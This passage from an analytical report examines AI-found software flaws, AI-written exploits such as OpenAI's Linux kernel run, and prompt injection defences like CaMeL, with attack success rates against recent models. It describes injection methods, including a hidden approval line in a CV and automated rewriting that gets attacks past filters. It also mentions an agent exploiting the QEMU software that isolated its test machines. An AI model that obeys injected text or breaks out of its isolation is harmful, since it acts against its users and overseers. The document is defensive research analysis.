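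Google's and Securin's findings are compatible, but neither implies the other. Memory corruption is a kind of mistake, and remote code execution is one possible result of exploiting it. Other mistakes can lead to the same result, such as the BeyondTrust flaw, a command injection that worked without a login.

All of this is evidence that AI has changed more than number and speed, but not that it has created new classes of weakness. Even the smaller groups Verma mentions, such as confusion between types of data and faulty cryptographic checks, have long had their own entries in MITRE's catalogue.

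A change in the mix can still matter to a company that runs the software. Many companies put a filter in front of their websites to block suspicious requests, which can stop many injection attempts. Verma points out that no filter rule will fix a memory error in nginx, a widely used web server. Someone has to correct the source code, test it and distribute the new version, and the company has to install it. This kind of fix is familiar, but the company can't make it alone and may have little protection while it waits.

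### Where people point the tools

Google's analysts think the difference largely reflects researchers' decision to aim AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning software broadly, according to Mascellino. Infrastructure programs often accept connections from a network, so a flaw in one is more likely to let a stranger run commands. Many are also written in older languages that leave memory management to the programmer. Human researchers given the same targets would probably have found a similar mix of flaws.

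Searches of other software support this explanation. AISLE lists 231 CVEs that its AI system found in 57 projects. One let logged-in staff without billing permission read information about patients' insurance claims in OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records. That flaw is a failure to check permissions, not a memory error. The low share of memory errors in Unit 42's search also supports this explanation.

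None of the three datasets compares what people and AI systems find when given the same code and the same amount of time. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the kinds of flaws found depend on the tool or on the code. The closest thing to such a test is perhaps curl, where AI tools have found only the usual kinds of error.

Missing credit is the other big problem with these comparisons. When VulnCheck first went looking for Project Glasswing's results in April, 75 CVE records mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited its researchers and one named Glasswing. Garrity has since widened the search to GitHub's advisories and the notes attached to changes in the Linux kernel, and also checks advisories by hand. By 9 November this had produced 442 CVEs, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's own dashboard had 230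 a week earlier. (The dashboard's larger total of 733 includes Anthropic's count of GitHub advisories.)

The 1,061 flaws in VulnCheck's analysis equal only about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of the year, and they come disproportionately from people with a reason to advertise their methods. Anthropic, for example, wants people to know about its findings. Garrity has no way to trace the flaws found by a freelance bug hunter who uses a language model and doesn't mention it.

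AI-found flaws that aren't credited to AI are counted in the comparison group, among the "other" CVEs. If they resemble the credited ones, the true difference between AI-found and human-found flaws is larger than Google and Securin measured. But they may well be different. If most of them are minor bugs in obscure website plugins, the typical AI-found flaw is less serious than the typical credited one, and the true difference is smaller. Better record-keeping would settle this. For now, the percentages describe only the flaws that people credit to AI.

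### The ordinary rate of attack

VulnCheck's and Securin's results on attacks conflict much less than they appear to:

| | VulnCheck | Securin |
|---|---|---|
| AI-found flaws with evidence of attacks | 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) | 4 of 185 (2.2%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.8% to 2.2% | 0.8% to 5.4% |
| Rate for CVEs in general | 1.4% | 0.52% |

The 95% interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the observed number reasonably well. Both ranges are wide because one group has only 14 cases and the other only four, and most of VulnCheck's range lies inside Securin's. The two companies' estimates of how often attackers use AI-found flaws are therefore consistent, but VulnCheck's rate for CVEs in general is almost three times Securin's.

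Most of that gap comes from the way Garrity calculated the 1.4%. During the half-year, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those with evidence of attacks, and Garrity divided that number by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, so they are in the numerator but can't be in the denominator.

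VulnCheck's own figures allow a rough correction. Without the 148 old flaws, the count is 347, or about 1.0% of the half-year's CVEs. That is still too high, because some of the 347 date from 2025. Garrity also counted roughly 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 that attackers had used within 31 days of publication. That is about 0.6%, which is too low because it leaves out later attacks. The comparable rate is between 0.6% and 1.0%, which brings it much closer to Securin's 0.52%.

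On that basis, VulnCheck's 1.3% attack rate for AI-found flaws is 1.3 to 2.3 times the ordinary rate. The correction assumes that the 1,061 AI-found flaws also date from 2026. If many are older, attackers have had longer to use them, and the multiple is too high.

Securin avoids the mismatch because it counted attacks only on CVEs published in 2026, of which 208 out of 40,323 were attacked. But its finding of "four times" rests on four attacked flaws among its 185, where the ordinary rate would predict about one. Chance alone would produce four or more about once in 60 tries, so the result is probably not due to chance. If only two had been attacked, the odds of getting at least that many by chance would have been about one in four, and the result would have been weak evidence of a higher rate.

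Attackers probably use flaws credited to AI somewhat more often than the average CVE. The most likely reason is again the choice of target. In VulnCheck's data, the products attacked through AI-found flaws include Windows, the Linux kernel, BeyondTrust and ActiveMQ, which attackers would want to get into no matter who found the flaw. The credit may also be biased, because people look into a flaw's history when attackers use it, and so are more likely to notice that an AI tool was involved.

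The attack rate is lower among the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. By November, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%, and Garrity argues that Anthropic's warnings don't match the evidence. But two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%, so the true rate could be well below or well above the ordinary one. Many of the 442 are also only weeks or months old.

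Verma mainly advises defenders not to judge an AI-found flaw by its class, and the data support this. Memory corruption makes up 18.4% of all 2026 CVEs but only 9.8% of those with a public exploit, so a company might reasonably give such flaws low priority. But 29 of the 185 AI-found flaws, mostly from these less-exploited classes, had a public exploit. That is nearly 16%, compared with 4.1% of CVEs in general. How widely people use the software seems to matter more than the type of flaw.

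A public exploit is weaker evidence of danger than an attack, though. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs from 2025 and attributed much of the year's growth to AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or didn't work. Such code could easily appear for a flaw that gets a lot of publicity because an AI found it.

### Whether attacks keep pace with disclosures

Any rate of attack depends on who keeps the list. For 2025, Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities and VulnCheck counted 884. The totals for 2026 differ just as much:

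| List | Period in 2026 | Flaws with evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August | 141 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | to 27 November | 324 |
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 |
| Zero Day Clock, several lists combined | January to August | 674 |

For its earlier report on zero-days in 2025, Google Cloud combined its own investigations with public reports it considered reliable. VulnCheck draws on a wider range of sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report at least one attack on its list, led by Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress. A third of the flaws on the list are in content management systems, the software people use to run websites. CISA's list is much more selective. Attackers tried 61 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws on the company's bait machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. The count for CISA comes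 from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), and the combined count comes from Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data.

The lists also differ on how fast attacks are growing, with attacks falling well behind disclosures in VulnCheck's list but almost keeping up in Google's. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. Google's count rose by roughly two thirds, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in January to August 2026, while the monthly average in Epoch AI's CVE data rose by 79%.

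Part of the explanation is that VulnCheck's data stop in June, while Google's include July and August. August alone had 22 zero-days, twice the monthly average for the year. CISA's list grew by 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than the 224 that KBY Technologies gives for 2025. That is a faster rise than VulnCheck found in the spring, but much slower than the rise in CVEs. On all three lists, attacks are increasing, but more slowly than disclosures.

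In VulnCheck's data, the number of exploited flaws per hundred new CVEs fell from 2.7 in the second half of 2023 to 1.4 in the first half of 2026. This offers little reassurance, because the ratio can fall without any change in what attackers do. Zero Day Clock's operators refuse to calculate it because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue numbers, which raises the count of CVEs. GitHub's work on its backlog lowers the ratio in the same way.

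Attacks also often come long after disclosure. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, 55 had been public for more than four years. The main AI search programmes began only in April and May, so the July analyses covered at most a few months of attacks on the flaws those programmes found. Nearly a third of the CVEs published between January and November appeared in the last two months of that period, so attackers have had only weeks to use them.

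## Exploits written with AI

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. One reason has always been the work of writing code that reliably exploits a flaw, which could take a specialist days or weeks. In 2026 both security researchers and criminals gave much of this work to language models, and there is now strong evidence that the models can do it. It is less clear how much owners' time to install a patch has shrunk, partly because the best-known measures of that time count different things.

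### What a patch gives away

Anyone can compare a program before and after a patch, and the changes show roughly where the flaw was. Open-source projects publish every changed line, often with a note explaining why. Makers of closed software release only the finished program, but tools for comparing two finished programs have existed for about twenty years. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and administrators have long called the next day "Exploit Wednesday".

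To exploit a flaw that an update fixes, an attacker has to find the one or two security changes among what may be hundreds, work out how an outsider could reach the old code, and get past the protections in a modern operating system. Few people could do this quickly, so owners who took a few weeks to update were often safe. Obscure products were safer still, because those few people had more worthwhile targets.

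Language models can now do a good part of the work of exploiting flaws that already have patches. The K-Repro project gave AI agents the public patches for 100 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel and asked them to reproduce the flaws. According to LinuxSecurity, the agents completed parts of the job that used to need experienced researchers. The Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview exploited in Anthropic's tests also already had patches.

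### From patch to attack without a person

In November Google's analysts found an attacker's AI tool for writing exploits on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the tool continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it with no human involved. It uses several language models, some from leading AI companies and some running on the operator's own machines.

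Two months earlier, the same analysts had said they knew of no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets. This one had evidently been used against real targets, since the server held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server also held ordinary tools for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked sites, so it isn't clear how much of the stolen data came from exploits that a model wrote.

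Google's analysts think attackers may get more from pointing models at patched flaws than from hunting for unknown ones, because a patch narrows what they have to study. This seems right, and it puts anyone who updates slowly at greater risk. State-backed groups were already working on published flaws in the spring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes a group known as APT45 that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and test exploits for them. The analysts doubt that the group could have managed so many exploits without AI.

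Two flaws in PaperCut's software for managing office printers show how little time organisations can now have to install a patch. Attackers were already using the flaws in late August, before they were publicly known. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers and the security company Huntress had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a much larger campaign hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, which monitors internet-wide attacks, believes those attackers also wrote their exploits with language models, according to Riley. In one case, they took full control of an organisation's network within minutes of getting in.

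Attackers were also trying to exploit CVE-2026-1731, the BeyondTrust flaw that Hacktron's AI agent had found, by 10 February 2026, only four days after BeyondTrust disclosed it on 6 February. BeyondTrust had fixed the servers it runs for customers before the disclosure, but organisations with their own servers had to install the patch themselves.

Counting this as an AI-written attack would be a mistake. AI's known contribution was finding the flaw, which was then reported to BeyondTrust through responsible disclosure. A demonstration exploit was already public by the time of the first attacks, so attackers didn't need a model to write one. They also had reason to know the product, since hackers had used a similar BeyondTrust flaw to get into the US Treasury in 2024. Four days is fast, but skilled attackers moved that quickly before language models could help them much.

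### 948 ways to take over a Linux machine

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel is the largest public demonstration of AI exploit-writing so far. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, describes a system of agents that finds flaws, confirms them, writes exploits and drafts patches. The agents started from the kernel's code rather than from published patches, so the run measures the work needed for the whole job. They used a model that OpenAI had not yet released, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies as GPT-6 Cyber.

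The agents examined about 7% of the kernel's code and reported 2,308 suspected flaws. They reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated test machines. For 948, they wrote working exploits that turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, and for another 291 they demonstrated an information leak. An attacker would already need some access to the machine to exploit any of the 948.

The often-quoted 30 hours is OpenAI's figure for reproducing the 1,724 flaws, as quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the running and analysis together took ten days, which is still very fast for 948 exploits.

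The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices for using its models, or $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws with a working exploit. A similar run in July, with an older model, cost $513,690 and produced working exploits for 166 flaws, or about $3,095 each. The cost per flaw fell by nearly 60% in three months, even though the kernel's developers had been fixing flaws in the meantime.

Developing the average successful exploit cost $359 of the $1,280, according to gagarin0 (2026), in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux*, a news item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. The rest paid for searching, confirming the flaws and drafting patches. An attacker who starts from somebody else's patch can skip much of the search, so their cost may be closer to $359.

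The $1,280 leaves out a good deal:

- the cost of training the model and building the system around it
- the pay of the researchers who reviewed exploits and patches before reporting them
- the time Linux maintainers spend on the reports
- any patch that turns out to be wrong and needs doing again

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, reports a test in which two leading models wrote patches for six serious and complex flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and didn't break anything else. Few patches passed, and some closed one route but left others open. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and the models were older than OpenAI's, but somebody competent still has to check the 948 drafts, which could be expensive.

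An attacker's costs would be different, because criminals don't need to write patches or report anything, but they do need access to a comparable model, a way into the victim's machine, and exploits that work on that particular system. OpenAI tested its 948 exploits on a common version of Linux with the usual protections switched on. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that only 21 worked in the more heavily protected setting that Google uses for its kernelCTF hacking contest.

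Dividing the cost of the whole run by those 21 exploits gives about $58,000 each. The run wasn't aimed at hardened systems, so this isn't a fair price for exploiting them, but it shows how much the $1,280 figure depends on the target. Still, human contestants had produced only 26 such exploits for kernelCTF in all of 2026. OpenNET also notes that other contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a single ordinary Linux exploit.

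In a sample of 166 exploits from the run, OpenAI found at least ten techniques unknown to the outside experts it consulted. These are new ways to exploit flaws rather than new kinds of flaw, and a patch that removes the flaw still defeats them. But companies waiting for a patch now have less reason to rely on the general protections that operating systems use to make memory errors hard to exploit. One agent also found a flaw in QEMU, the software isolating the test machines, and the system wrote an exploit for it.

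When the run ended, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for 43, partly through their own work, unrelated to OpenAI. They were discussing another 299 in public, where attackers could also read about them. The remaining 545, more than half of the total, were in none of these groups. OpenAI has sent the maintainers hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious flaws, and is withholding the details of its new techniques.

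### The zero-day with an invented severity score

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool, which Google has not named, for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit let someone who already had a valid username and password skip the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google did so before the attack could go ahead, but Google says only that it "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

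The evidence of AI authorship comes from the exploit's code. The script was full of tutorial-style explanatory notes, which a criminal has little reason to write. It also had detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout, and a severity score for the flaw that nobody had ever assigned. Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that a model helped both find the flaw and write the exploit, but doubts that the model was Google's own Gemini.

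The invented score is the most persuasive evidence that AI wrote the script, since language models often make up plausible facts and exploit writers seldom do. But all of these clues are about who wrote the script, and a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. The case that AI also found the flaw depends more on its type, which models are good at noticing. Google's conclusion that AI found the flaw deserves less confidence than its conclusion that AI wrote the script.

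The flaw itself was a faulty assumption about trust. A developer had written an exception into the program so that it treated certain logins as safe and didn't ask for the second step. Programmers have made this sort of mistake for as long as programs have had logins. It closely resembles the fixed password in the security camera, because in both cases the way in is part of the program and works for anyone who discovers it. Removing the exception, which fixes the flaw, is also a familiar remedy.

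Older automated tools rarely catch such a mistake because the code runs exactly as its author wrote it. Fuzzing misses it because letting the wrong person in doesn't crash the program. Other scanners trace an outsider's input through the code only to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command. To see the problem, a reader has to understand that the program is supposed to require two steps from everyone and notice that one line contradicts this.

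Human reviewers can find flaws by comparing what a piece of code does with what its author seems to have intended, but they are slow and expensive. Language models can do some of this work, though Google Threat Intelligence Group says they still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies. If the models improve, the effect will go beyond speed, because a category of old mistakes that people mostly found by patient reading will become cheap to search for.

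Google also saw some attackers experiment with giving a model more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting site had gathered between 2010 and 2016. They wanted the model to read code more like an experienced reviewer. This approach would make little sense if today's programs no longer contained the same kinds of mistakes.

### Three ways to time an attack

If AI makes exploits quicker to write, attacks should come sooner after disclosure. Three security companies publish figures on this, and they seem to conflict. VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a mean of minus seven days. Rapid7, which sells software for finding and managing vulnerabilities, reports a median of five days and a mean of 28.5.

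| | VulnCheck | Mandiant | Rapid7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | CVE record published | patch released | flaw published |
| Clock stops | evidence of an attack | first known attack | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| Latest figure | median 80 days | mean −7 days | median 5 days, mean 28.5 days |
| Period | first half of 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Earlier figure | 120 days in 2025 | 5 days in 2023 | 8.5 and 61 days in 2024 |

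Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers use some flaws before a patch exists, and each of those counts as a negative number of days. A few very early attacks can pull the mean down to a week before the patch even if most attacks come after it. Suppose attackers used one flaw 70 days before its patch and four others 1, 5, 9 and 20 days after theirs. The mean would be minus seven days, but the median would be plus five, and users would have had at least a day to install the patch for four of the five flaws.

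Adding a sixth flaw, first attacked after 80 days, and five more that had been public for years would make the median of all eleven 80 days, even though the first five are unchanged. VulnCheck's list includes many such old flaws, and the 55 that were more than four years old would alone add over 160 days to a mean for the half-year. Mandiant's mean could hardly be negative if its sample had a similar share of them.

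Rapid7 measures the time until CISA, a US government agency, lists a flaw, so its figure partly reflects how quickly CISA works. It also leaves out every flaw that CISA doesn't list, which is most of those on VulnCheck's list. The flaws CISA does list tend to be in products that US government agencies use, and attackers exploit those quickly. For a company deciding how fast to patch a well-known product, Rapid7's five days is probably a better guide than VulnCheck's 80, but neither is a safe period to wait.

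All three measures have fallen, but AI can't explain most of the drop in Mandiant's. Its mean was 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and had fallen to five by 2023, when language models were of little use for writing exploits. The latest figure covers 2025, and Anthropic found that even in early 2026 its models almost never produced an exploit unaided, though attackers may have had some help from AI with smaller tasks.

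In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days used by attackers in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a surge in zero-days doesn't explain the latest fall in Mandiant's mean either. The mean could have gone below zero because attackers used patched flaws sooner or because investigators discovered that some secret attacks had begun earlier than anyone thought, and the mean alone can't distinguish these explanations.

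VulnCheck's drop from 120 days to 80 fits the arrival of AI better, but it could have another cause. The year's jump in new CVEs gave attackers many more recent flaws to choose from, so the flaws they used would be newer on average even if nobody wrote exploits any faster. Some of the 40 days may be due to AI, but the figures aren't enough to tell how many.

Google Threat Intelligence Group goes further and says that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. The individual cases from August onwards support this more than the averages do, because none of the three companies' figures covers those months. PaperCut and the patch-reading tool are the kind of early evidence one would expect if AI were speeding up attacks on patched flaws, but they are only two cases, and the evidence of AI's role in one of them is GreyNoise's belief.

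Even up-to-date averages might miss the change, because two of the measures count only the time to the first attack. In the PaperCut case, the first attacks came before disclosure, so Mandiant's method would give a negative number and leave out the campaign that hit hundreds of organisations four days after disclosure. AI probably matters most to that second wave, when attackers with less skill or patience copy what a few experts have already done. An ordinary company is much more likely to face the second wave than the first, and measuring how soon it arrives would require recording when attacks on each flaw become widespread.

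## Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL injection

In the cases discussed so far, AI found or exploited flaws in ordinary software. Prompt injection, in which a language model follows an attacker's text instead of its user's request, is a weakness of AI systems themselves. Security specialists often compare it with SQL injection, because in both attacks a stranger's input is treated as a command. If the two are similar enough to be fixed the same way, developers already know how to fix prompt injection and only have to do it. Otherwise, companies that use language models may have to accept the risk.

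Researchers first studied direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into a chatbot, in 2022. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the indirect form to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. The indirect form is more worrying because the attacker needs no access to the victim's system. The attacker only has to write an email, a hotel review or a web page that the model will read later, and the user may never see the text.

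### How the database fix works

The vulnerable version of the news site's program pastes the article number from the web address into the command and sends the database the result as a single string. The database relies on punctuation to determine where the value stops and the command resumes, and a visitor can put punctuation in the address.

A parameterised query splits the work into separate steps:

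1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the article number belongs.
2. The database reads the command and settles what operation it will carry out.
3. The program sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the placeholder.
4. The database looks for an article whose number matches that text.

If the visitor typed a SQL command, the database looks for an article with that text as its number and finds none. It doesn't run the command because it parsed the query before the text arrived. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so a more sophisticated attack is no more likely to succeed.

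A language model has no equivalent of step 2. An application that summarises web pages joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens. Special marker tokens usually show where each part begins, but they belong to the same sequence, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give the text after them. Any token in the sequence can influence what the model generates. A developer can add an instruction to treat the web page purely as data, and the model will usually follow it, but that instruction is also part of the sequence.

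The lack of a division between instructions and data is also part of what makes the models useful. Someone who asks an assistant to deal with the requests in a colleague's email wants it to act on text that another person wrote, whereas nobody wants a database to run an article number as a command.

### The NCSC's argument

David C uses this difference to argue against the comparison in an NCSC article from December 2025. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. Developers can scan CVs for such sentences, train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, or mark the CV clearly as data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They make the attack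 harder but don't rule it out.

The article warns especially against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Ma and colleagues provide good evidence for this. In their test with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, a purpose-built filter called PIGuard stopped every hand-written attack. They then had another language model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, with each version's success rate as its only feedback. The attacks' success rate rose from zero to 28%.

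David C recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a program that acts with someone else's authority. Developers should assume that an attacker can make the model use any of its tools, and should restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule, from an online discussion involving Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", is that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it reads. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was already allowed to do, so it couldn't read its owner's private files. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

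Without a built-in boundary between instructions and data, nobody can guarantee that a prompt injection attack will fail. That doesn't determine how often attacks succeed, however, and training might make success very rare. Even so, a low success rate is a weaker kind of protection than a parameterised query, which an attacker can't defeat through repeated attempts.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

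*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Semgrep, takes the opposing view that agents have an old problem with an old solution. The post traces the problem to an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a protected directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the one to receive the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

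Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. Checking for forbidden file names would have meant revising the compiler whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't pass one for the billing file because the customer doesn't have one.

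An email assistant that acts on a stranger's instructions with its owner's authority is in much the same position as that compiler. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks that a language model, unlike a classic confused deputy, can't be fixed. I think the difference is how much the programmer knows.

The compiler's programmers knew which line of code saved the statistics and which saved the debugging output, so they could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no separate lines of code for acting on behalf of its owner and acting on behalf of an email's sender. If the model has both sets of permissions, it has to choose which to use, and injected text can influence that choice.

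Capabilities can still work if ordinary software outside the model holds them and determines which ones apply, so Semgrep's remedy is compatible with David C's diagnosis. The practical issue is how much useful work an agent can do under these restrictions.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known attempt to build Hardy's idea into an agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a workplace chat and send him the time of a meeting.

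A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program to read the messages, extract Bob's address and send the note. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs this program and operates the tools. To find the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter labels the value with its origin and with who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, written in ordinary code, that allows or blocks the action.

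This is much like a parameterised query, because the privileged model fixes the form of the program before a stranger's text arrives, and the text can only fill a slot. But a slot is more dangerous in an agent's program than in a database query. If a malicious chat message substitutes another address for Bob's, the program will run exactly as written and send the note to the wrong person. The labels and policies are meant to catch this, but somebody has to write the policies well. A policy that rejects every address found in a chat would block the legitimate task along with the attack.

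CaMeL stops nearly every attack in most tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successes in 629 attacks, and *CapLite* (2026) reports 20 in 13,935. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to the defence, and found CaMeL the most effective overall.

CaMeL makes agents much less useful. In the *SecureClaw* test, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while one using the paper's own design completed 59. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut the success rate of newly generated attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but scored 27.5% for usefulness. A defence that has another language model clean the incoming text let 7.5% of the attacks through and scored 90% for usefulness. Many people would probably accept a few more percentage points of risk for an assistant that usually completes its tasks.

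Nearly all of these figures come from researchers with a rival design to promote. Even Ma and several colleagues helped design another of the ten defences they tested. CaMeL also needs careful preparation. The privileged model writes its program before it sees what any tool returns, so developers must first document the exact format of every tool's output, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out. Researchers comparing CaMeL with other defences may not do this carefully, which could explain some of the failed tasks.

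The protection also depends on the setup. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that work through a command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. This result applies to that adaptation, not to CaMeL in general. A plausible explanation is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a policy has little to check.

Estimates of the extra time and computing vary a lot:

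- *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical task, and 2.7 times as many output tokens.
- *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays 10 to 100 times those of an unprotected agent, with averages of 165 seconds per task on one model and 105 on another.
- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer's screen, and spent $5.40 on model use for 17 tasks, not counting a model that ran locally.

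Each task costs about 32 cents, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than delays and failed tasks. *CapLite* describes a design that stopped every attack at less than a fifth of CaMeL's cost but was no more useful. Three looser defences in the same test completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks but let through 214 to 676 attacks. The tests used small models, so stronger ones might lose less usefulness.

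Some requests don't suit this kind of protection. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. A user might specify everything, ask the agent to pay a bill after reading the amount from a file, or ask it to do everything on an online to-do list. With no defence, hand-written attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on tasks like the to-do list, and 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds. CaMeL can't set the program in advance for a to-do list, because the instructions are in the outside text.

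Other designs have the same limit. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose design patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". The known remedy for a confused deputy therefore only partly works on prompt injection. It can protect an agent with a narrow, predictable job, but much of the appeal of agents is that users don't have to spell out the job.

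### Success rates against the newest models

AI companies also train their models to resist injected text. The models, including Anthropic's Claude, have improved quickly, but their progress is difficult to measure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

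If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% after ten attempts and about 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, so the model must consistently resist some attacks and give way to others fairly soon. Even so, the rate for one attempt greatly understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

The setting matters just as much. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

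By the summer, Anthropic was reporting no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's own test, gives the same Opus 5 a rate of 10.0%. Its results for some of the newest models are:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
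|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |

PromptArmor gave the models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adapted attacks its researchers had found against real products. The margins of error are consistent with roughly 200 test cases per model, so the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon would mean about five successful attacks. The order of the top few models is therefore uncertain.

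The vendors have opposite incentives in reporting these numbers. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises its test as the one that succeeds most often, while Anthropic sells the model that it reports as nearly immune. Neither figure predicts how often attacks would succeed against a particular company's agent, because that depends on the agent's tools and safeguards and on the attacker's persistence.

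Newer models are not always safer, either. In PromptArmor's test, OpenAI improved from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, but Moonshot's Kimi worsened from 31.4% with K3 to 50.0% with K3.1 Pro, an increase too large to be explained by the margin of error.

Low scores can also mean that a test is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used tests, so they could no longer measure improvement. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find harder cases.

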